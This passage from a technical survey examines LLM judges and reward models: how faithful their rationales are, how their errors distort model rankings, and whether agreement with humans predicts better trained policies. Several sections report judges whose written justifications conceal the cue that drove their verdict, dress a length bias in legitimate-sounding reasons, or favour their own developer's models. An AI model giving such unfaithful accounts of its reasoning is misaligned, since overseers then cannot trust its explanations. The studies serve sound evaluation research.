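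They then trained judges to prefer the better of two rationales that had both led to the correct verdict. Adding about 3,000 such pairs raised the share of RM-Bench items that a judge got right in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. The method still relies on language models to identify the important differences, so it replaces the reference with another model's judgment.

### Reasons that may not have caused the verdict

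A rationale can pass any of these checks without describing what led to the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible reason for a choice from its actual source, and argues that fluent rationales are evidence only that a model can produce plausible reasons.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by adding an irrelevant note to each answer that dated it to 1950 or 2025, then swapping the notes. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its written justifications never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its justifications and still shifted by 32 points. The judges were older models that wrote only short justifications, so longer reasoning might reveal more.

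*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning a cue that influenced the verdict, and notes that a model may also mention a cue only to reject it. In the date experiment, however, the answers stayed the same across the swap, so any reason based on their content would have supported the same verdict both times.

Judges can also favour longer text while giving reasons that sound legitimate. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two equivalent summaries with redundant text and asked five small open models to judge the pairs. The share of verdicts for the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that favoured the longer text. The increase was 9 to 14 points when the prompt listed criteria such as completeness and fluency, and 2 points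 or less when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring. These results suggest that asking for better-sounding reasons can make a shortcut harder to detect, though they have no confidence intervals and cover only summaries.

R-Align could have a similar effect if it taught the judge to write better rationales without changing how it reaches its verdicts. The policy results are evidence against this. A policy receives only the verdict as its reward, so if R-Align did produce better policies, it must have changed some verdicts. But checking the reasoning may not be what helped, because the reference rationales also passed on information from Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model, that the agreement reward did not provide.

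R-Align did not remove every irrelevant influence. Sun and colleagues tested the 8B version on HelpSteer3 and found that swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 28% of pairs.

### Human reasons as a checklist

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the reasons people gave also appear in the judge's rationale, rather than whether the rationale contains the decisive point. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the reviewers' comments into separate points, keeping only specific criticisms. They used pairs with three to seven points each, averaging 4.4.

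The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them with the human ones. Each match gets a score from 0 to 1, and no reason can count twice, so one broad complaint can't match several specific ones. The pair's rationale consistency is

consistency = total match score / number of human reasons

One example is a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The reviewers preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose B because it used emojis, labelled its options clearly and claimed to be under 100 characters. None of these reasons matched the reviewers' points, so its consistency was 0%. The larger o3 also chose B, but it checked the length and identified the missing name, and it matched three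 of the reviewers' four points.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the strongest stayed under 40% consistency. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's. They call reaching correct verdicts for poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, which the experiments don't show.

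The 40% figure and R-Align's results appear to conflict because they measure different things. In R-Align, Gemini-3-Pro gave a failing rationale for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on the same dataset. If reviewers list four problems and a judge names only the decisive one, its rationale passes R-Align's check, but its consistency is 25%. The consistency score also includes pairs on which the judge's verdict is wrong, gives little or no credit for vague points, and doesn't count praise for the better answer.

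A judge may give valid reasons that the reviewers didn't mention, so a consistency of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons are wrong. The human list also combines comments from several reviewers, so a single reviewer would probably miss some of the points too. Wang and colleagues don't report how well one person's reasons match another's, so the scores have no human baseline.

The measure is more informative when used to compare versions of the same judge. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

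Wang and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that multiplies the agreement reward by a score for the rationale. This score, called average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is only 0.16. Rewarding the rationale without the verdict didn't work, because the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

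The combined reward raised consistency to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained judge's score. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained with the combined reward was also more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone, scoring 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, against 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the gain from 19.1% to 21.2% was within the margin of error.

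### Learning from written feedback

Both of these rewards need a model to grade each rationale. Hong and colleagues instead train the judge directly from the rater's written reason, using self-distillation. One model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives the question and the two answers and writes a judgment. The teacher also receives the rater's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference. At each word of the student's judgment, the teacher calculates the probability of each possible next word, without writing a judgment of its own. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

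The loss at each word is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The words that name or define criteria make up only a sixth of the text but account for 44% of the total loss, so much of the training concerns the choice of criteria.

Seeing the rater's reason can make the teacher more or less certain than the student. When the task was to explain code, the rater wrote that the better answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher assigned a probability of 0.97 to "Correctness" as the next criterion. When the task was to write a story that had to include verifiable details, the student assigned 0.83 to "Originality", while the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

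Hong and colleagues suspected that the very certain cases mainly teach the judge to repeat particular words, so they tried leaving out the 70% of positions where the feedback most increased the teacher's certainty. The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge.

| Test | Agreement reward | Self-distillation, all words | Self-distillation, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
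| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Including all words raised scores on subjective tests but lowered them elsewhere, so the average hardly changed. Selecting words raised the average by about two points. This improvement may be slightly overstated, because the 70% setting was the best of four on these same benchmarks. Selecting a random 30% of words gave an average of 79.6, which suggests that the choice of words matters, not just the number.

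The judges also differed when choosing among new answers. Another model wrote eight responses to each creative writing prompt, and each judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen responses with a fixed set of reference answers. Responses chosen by the judge trained on the agreement reward won 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the judge trained by self-distillation on all words and 63.2% for the one trained by self-distillation on selected words. No person rated these responses, so the win rates measure agreement with Claude Sonnet 5's preferences.

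When Hong and colleagues replaced the raters' sentences with rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long, a smaller judge's average accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7%. They suggest that the rubrics added criteria that had little to do with the actual preference.

The method depends on the reason the rater wrote. If a rater preferred answer B on the bond question because it was "more detailed", the teacher would give more weight to detail as a criterion, and nothing in the loss would encourage checking the direction of interest rates.

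## Ranking answers and models with a judge chosen for its agreement

Developers use judges to rank both answers and models. In best-of-n, a judge ranks several answers to one prompt. On a leaderboard, it ranks models by their average results over many prompts. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and PPE rank the judges themselves by how often they match the labels.

Best-of-n needs a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones for the same prompt. Scoring them all too high by the same amount doesn't change which one is picked. A leaderboard can still rank models correctly when the judge gets many single answers wrong, provided the errors don't favour some models over others. An overall agreement rate doesn't directly measure either of these abilities.

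### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the dataset, which many teams would accept. The paper then measures how much the judge's choices improve on random ones:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

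Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, and a random choice among four would manage about 25%.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. Some prompts get good answers from every model, and scoring all of those answers highly raises the correlation but doesn't help choose among them. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them equally, a random pick among them has an average quality of 0.74.

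Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Including 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately unhelpful answer, raised both figures. Direct comparison also takes more computation as n grows, since four answers form six pairs.

Creative writing is a harder test because there is no answer key. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built the *LitBench* benchmark from pairs of stories on a Reddit writing forum, counting the story with more upvotes as the better one. They dropped pairs with similar vote counts. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the votes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. A reward model and an LLM judge trained on 43,827 older pairs both reached 78%. When the trained LLM judge had to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell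 to 72%.

Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked them with the trained reward model. Crowd workers compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, with 10 to 13 people voting on each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

The drop from 78% to 56.4% may exaggerate the reward model's loss of accuracy, because upvotes combine the opinions of many readers, while each of the new votes is one person's. If a single reader picks the better story only 60% of the time, with errors independent of the model's, 56.4% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of 82%. Still, a reader shown the stories that the reward model ranked first and last out of 64 is only slightly more likely to prefer the one ranked first.

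### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose model X truly beats model Y in 54% of comparisons. Two judges compare their answers:

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Right when X's answer is better | 60% | 85% |
| Right when Y's answer is better | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement with people | 60% | 91.9% |
| Measured win rate for X | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Ranking | Correct | Reversed |

Judge C makes far more mistakes, but they mostly cancel out. It wrongly decides 21.6% of comparisons against X and 18.4% in X's favor. The net loss of 3.2 points is smaller than X's four-point lead. Judge D errs on only 8.1% of comparisons, but all of those errors count against X.

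Judge C needs about 15,000 comparisons before a win rate of 50.8% is two standard errors above one half, whereas about 600 human votes would be enough at 54%. With judge D, more data only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with agreement rate r can shift a model's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85% agreement found on MT-bench, the gap must exceed 30 points. To separate models two points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the judge's errors on one model raise its score and all its errors on the other lower it.

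Dorner and colleagues also say that such lopsided errors are likely when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models get all of those right and some of the others too, so their accuracies are 85% and 90%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the models score 95% and 90%, and the weaker model ranks first, because the judge marks a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge isn't. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test. The ranking changed a great deal but didn't fully reverse.

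Errors that affect all models equally distort rankings much less. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that LLMs mark many more search results as relevant than people do, but are about equally lenient towards every search system. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), one judge's scores averaged 0.17 higher than another's on a 0-to-1 scale, but the two judges' scores for 2,070 runs had a correlation of 0.92.

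With only two possible scores, treating all models alike is enough for a judge to rank them correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this guarantee fails with three or more. Suppose model P's answers always deserve a 2 out of 3, while model Q's deserve a 3 on 45% of prompts and a 1 on the rest. Their true averages are 2.0 and 1.9. A judge that scores the 1s and 3s correctly but gives the 2s an average of 1.2 would rank Q first, even though it applies the same standard to both models.

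### Judges tested as rankers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of judges as rankers. In it, 48 judges scored the answers of 63 models to 500 prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 came from using ten LLMs in four ways each. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about one in twelve pairs of models. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

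Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests them on single pairs of answers, were not always better at ranking models. Gera and colleagues note that their prompts differed somewhat from RewardBench's, and that some developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on the benchmark.

Two traits were associated with a judge's ranking ability. The first was low bias, meaning that the judge's win rates for a model were close to the human ones. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They also ranked GPT-4-0613 too low, at a median rank of 38th, compared with 27th in the human ranking. Judges whose bias varied more between models tended to rank them less accurately (r = −0.56).

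The second trait was decisiveness. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it over 90% of the time. Decisiveness correlated with better ranking of models (r = 0.55). A judge that exaggerates the gap between two models still puts the same one ahead, and it needs fewer prompts to reveal the gap.

Judges that scored answers one at a time generally ranked models better than judges that compared each answer with one from a fixed model. In the best-of-n experiment, however, direct comparison worked much better than scoring answers individually. The difference is probably because model rankings average scores over 500 prompts, so ties on single prompts matter little.

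The human ranking in JuStRank came from votes on different prompts from the ones the judges scored. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by giving five judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had already voted on. The comparisons covered nine models, and the users' votes showed a statistically clear winner for 23 pairs of them. The last column gives the number of these pairs for which the judge also found a clear winner, and how often the judge and the users favored the same model.

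| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's τ | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Haiku's kappa was low, but its ranking was nearly the same as the human one. Kappa was low partly because the human votes contained no ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a mismatch. Between 12% and 22% of the judges' verdicts were ties, usually because the judge's preference changed when the answers swapped places.

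The judges with higher kappas also ranked the models better, so agreement on single items was useful for choosing among these judges, but much less useful for deciding whether a judge's ranking was good enough. The evidence is limited, because a τ of 0.89 and one of 0.67 differ only in the order of four pairs of models.

Where a judge matched people well, it needed less data than they did. On 22 pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human winner with 25 verdicts, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Opus failed to reproduce the human winner reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16. Part of the problem was that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own companies, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

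Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite caught no mistakes, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. When two judges agree, a researcher without human labels can't tell whether the check has removed mistakes or the judges share them.

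LLM judges' rankings can match human rankings even less well on specialised tasks. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that the rank correlation between LLM judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

### Benchmarks built to reproduce a human leaderboard

By 2024, developers of automatic benchmarks were evaluating their designs by their agreement with Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Arena prompts. GPT-4-Turbo rated the prompts on qualities such as specificity and the need for specialist knowledge, and the team kept 500 hard ones. A judge then compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

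Li and colleagues argued that a rank correlation is not enough, because it ignores how certain the ranking is. They added three measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement with confidence gives a pair 1 point if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the models and agree on the winner, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either can't separate them. The pair rank Brier score accounts for how confidently the benchmark predicts each pair's winner. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong predictions raise the score most. The figures below cover 20 leading models of the time.

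| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

MT-bench's agreement score is low mainly because it can't separate the models. If the average covered all pairs, as the definition requires, agreement with confidence could never exceed separability. It does exceed separability for both Arena-Hard and MT-bench, so the calculation must have left out some pairs, perhaps those that Chatbot Arena couldn't separate.

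AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge's preference for long answers made the results easy to manipulate. When told to answer in as much detail as possible, the baseline model raised its own win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and when told to be concise it fell to 22.9%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression:

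P(model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. Once the regression is fitted, setting this term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The range for the same three prompts narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

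In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the same benchmark had a Spearman correlation of only 0.92. One likely reason is that they compared 20 leading models, whereas a longer list contains more weak models that are easy to rank.

The 2024 figures no longer describe how such benchmarks perform. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 750 prompts, on 22 newer models in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average τ with the Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.48, which means that about 26% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 10% at a τ of 0.80. Some of the drop may come from the prompts, because the human ranking covers all kinds of text requests while the benchmark has only difficult questions and creative writing.

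The correlation also depended on the baseline model, ranging from 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 to 0.58 with Qwen3-32B. The o3 model beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. Models in the middle of the ranking made better baselines.

Even with a good baseline, too few prompts produce different results to separate close competitors. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ. Detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. On average, only 54% of prompts produced different results, so the benchmark would need about 1,143 prompts. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from model development, so they tested judges on systems closer in capability.

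### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

Some benchmarks have an answer key, so the judge can be checked against more than opinions. One of them, tau2-bench, tests AI agents that handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Its native scoring compares the database after each conversation with the correct final state. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared these scores with pass-or-fail verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini, which read the transcripts.

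When the judge was run twice on the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it matched native scoring on only 56.2% of the 2,160 conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring marked as failing, and failed only 17 that native scoring marked as passing.

With native scoring as the label, the judge's true positive rate is 98.5% and its false positive rate is 92.3%, so Youden's J is 0.06. If two agents' success rates differed by ten points, this judge would show a gap of about 0.6 points. Running it again would hardly help, since it nearly always gives the same verdict.

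Native scoring also makes mistakes, so two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic results. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched native scoring 81.8% of the time and the judge 58.4% of the time, after weighting to represent all conversations. The labelled set included 11 cases in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy.

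A simple rule caught all 11 incorrect conversations by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. The rule has an advantage over the judge models because it uses part of the answer key. The strongest judge model that Im tried passed six of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A judge can also miss problems because it doesn't see what a user sees. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,858 pairs of web applications that users had voted on. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time when it read only the code. When another model first clicked through both applications and recorded the results, agreement rose to 69.1%. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no significant gain.

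### Correcting the verdicts with a few human labels

A team with some human labels can use them to correct a large number of judge verdicts. The simplest method is to solve the prevalence formula for the true win rate, x = (y − FPR) / J. Judge D never wrongly prefers X and has a true positive rate of 0.85, so X's measured win rate of 45.9% becomes 0.459 / 0.85 = 54%, which puts X ahead again.

Dividing by J also magnifies random error, and for the tau2-bench judge it would multiply that error by about 16. The team must also estimate the two error rates from labelled examples, and those rates may differ from one model to the next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and has an extension that lets them vary between groups of outputs.

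Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate error rates. It takes the judge's average over many unlabelled items and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a few labelled ones:

estimate = (average judge verdict on N unlabelled items) + (average of human label − judge verdict on n labelled items)

Suppose judge D compares models X and Y on 10,000 prompts, and people label another 400. The judge's win rate for X is 45.9%. On the labelled prompts, the human win rate is 8.1 points higher than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 54%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, too large to show that X is better.

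The correction can also make matters worse. With judge C, the standard error would rise to 3.2 points, because the difference between its verdicts and the human labels is noisier than the labels themselves. The usual solution is to give the judge a weight that depends on how well its verdicts correlate with the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that, even with unlimited judge verdicts, the gain is then equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most

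1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For judge C, this factor is 1.04, so its verdicts are almost worthless. For judge D, it is 3.6. The judge that ranked the models backwards is by far the more useful one once there are labels to correct it.

Dorner and colleagues then prove a limit for the newest models. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model being evaluated, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most two. A team could therefore do at least as well by doubling its human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

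For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but provides no information. A better judge might reject all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. It would also agree with the labels 90% of the time, but adding its verdicts to the human labels would be worth having 1.8 times as many labels.

The proof covers scores of 0 or 1, labelled items chosen at random, and corrections that are right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-bench, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

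The limit doesn't apply when judging a task is much easier than doing it, or when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model. It also doesn't apply to judge D, whose agreement of 91.9% is well above X's win rate of 54%. Choosing the items to label more carefully can also help somewhat, though for the strongest models the gains over the same sampling without a judge rarely exceeded a factor of two.

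### Ranking the judges themselves

Judge leaderboards have the same problems as model leaderboards. A judge's position depends on the test items, the prompt and the measure of agreement.

PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, covers all three uses of a judge. It measures agreement on single votes, how closely the judge's ranking of 20 models matches the voters', and how often the judge picks the correct one of two answers sampled from the same model. It also tests reward models on choosing the best of up to 32 answers. RewardBench 2 is closer to best-of-n than the first version was, because in most of its items the judge must find one good answer among four.

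In the PPE results on checkable answers, Claude 3.5's rank as a judge varied with the prompt and the subject. It picked the correct answer 68% of the time with Arena-Hard's prompt, which tells the judge to work out its own solution first, and 59% with AlpacaEval's. That moved it from just behind the best reward model to below most of them. With the better prompt, it led on mathematics at 86% but got only 54% on coding, where a reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 74%.

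Small differences between the top judges may also be due to chance. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues ranked Llama-3-70B first of 54 judges by correlation with human scores, but Mixtral-8x22B had a higher Cohen's kappa, 0.813 against 0.811. A test with 1,994 answers is too small to separate two judges that close.

*RankJudge* (2026) avoids this by making the differences between judges large. Its 21 judges compare pairs of synthetic conversations in which one is clearly worse by design, and the judges' ratings span nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. The ranking stayed stable with a different rating method or fewer items. It precisely ranks how well judges spot planted flaws, but that may not be what matters to people choosing between two good answers.

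## Whether a judge that agrees more with humans trains better models

A leaderboard of judges helps with training only if the judges near the top also produce better policies.

### Nine reward models and the policies they trained

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models and found that agreement with humans was a useful predictor of how well the trained policies did. They collected 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each. Each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, its top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Chatbot Arena users voted on these models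 without knowing which was which.

A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted its policy's score with these users, with a correlation of 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's results on its weaker kinds of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit its reward model's weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots, measured by Spearman's or Kendall's correlation, barely predicted its policy's score. Among these nine models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

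The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only nine reward models and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Accuracy also had the highest correlation of a dozen measures, which may be partly luck. The policies' scores differed little, ranging from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. The scores came from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, so the experiment shows that reward models that predict users' votes train policies that win those votes, but not that the policies' answers were more correct.

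The training was also offline. Each reward model did all its scoring before training began, so it never scored outputs from a policy that had changed. Only the order of its scores affected the training pairs, so a reward model that separated good and bad answers narrowly did as well as one that separated them widely. Frick and colleagues warn that an online method such as PPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring new outputs, may require different qualities in a reward model.

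### Best-of-n and PPO give different winners

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models in both uses. For best-of-n, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice among them hardly mattered.

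They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on the same kind of prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with preference labels flipped | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
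| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them using PPO spanned 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks in best-of-n, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

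Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's performance is 0.72. Without the three models that had flipped labels, it is −0.72. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to detect a badly broken reward model, but not to choose among the other 14, where higher scores tended to go with worse policies.

Malik and colleagues attribute the result to how well the reward model matches the policy. A mismatch can come from the model the reward model was built on or from the prompts in its training data. Even a small difference in origin seems to matter, since Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Loosening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

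The cause is less clear. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the Tulu policy's own answers, so they could rank its outputs at the start of training. The poor results probably came from how these reward models scored new outputs during training, or from the size of their score differences, which best-of-n ignores. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but they don't show that this caused the poor results.

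The PPO figures come from a single starting policy, and each comes from the best checkpoint across several settings. Picking the best checkpoint hides runs that later got worse and makes the reward models look more alike. The table still supports the practical advice of Malik and colleagues, who recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy instead of downloading the reward model.

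### Why the order of the scores is not enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason why best-of-n and reinforcement learning can favour different judges. Accuracy depends only on how a judge orders outputs. So does best-of-n, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. PPO and GRPO belong to a family called policy-gradient methods, in which the size of the rewards matters too. What counts is the variance of the reward over outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

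variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two outputs that the policy samples for the same prompt. If the judge gives nearly the same score to all the policy's outputs, the variance is close to zero and the policy gets almost no training signal.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability. Judge E ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Judge F orders two of the six pairs wrongly but spreads its scores widely.

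| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Judge E | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Judge F | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4 of 6 | 0.10 |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer. If p is the probability of an answer, the average true quality of such a policy initially rises at the rate

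Σ p² × (judge's score − average score) × (true quality − average quality)

This comes to 0.0006 with judge E and 0.0125 with judge F, so the policy improves 20 times faster with the less accurate judge. With enough training, though, judge F's policy settles on answer 3, which has a quality of 0.6, while judge E's would eventually reach answer 4, which is better. In best-of-4, judge E picks the better answer straight away.

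For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / variance^(1/3)

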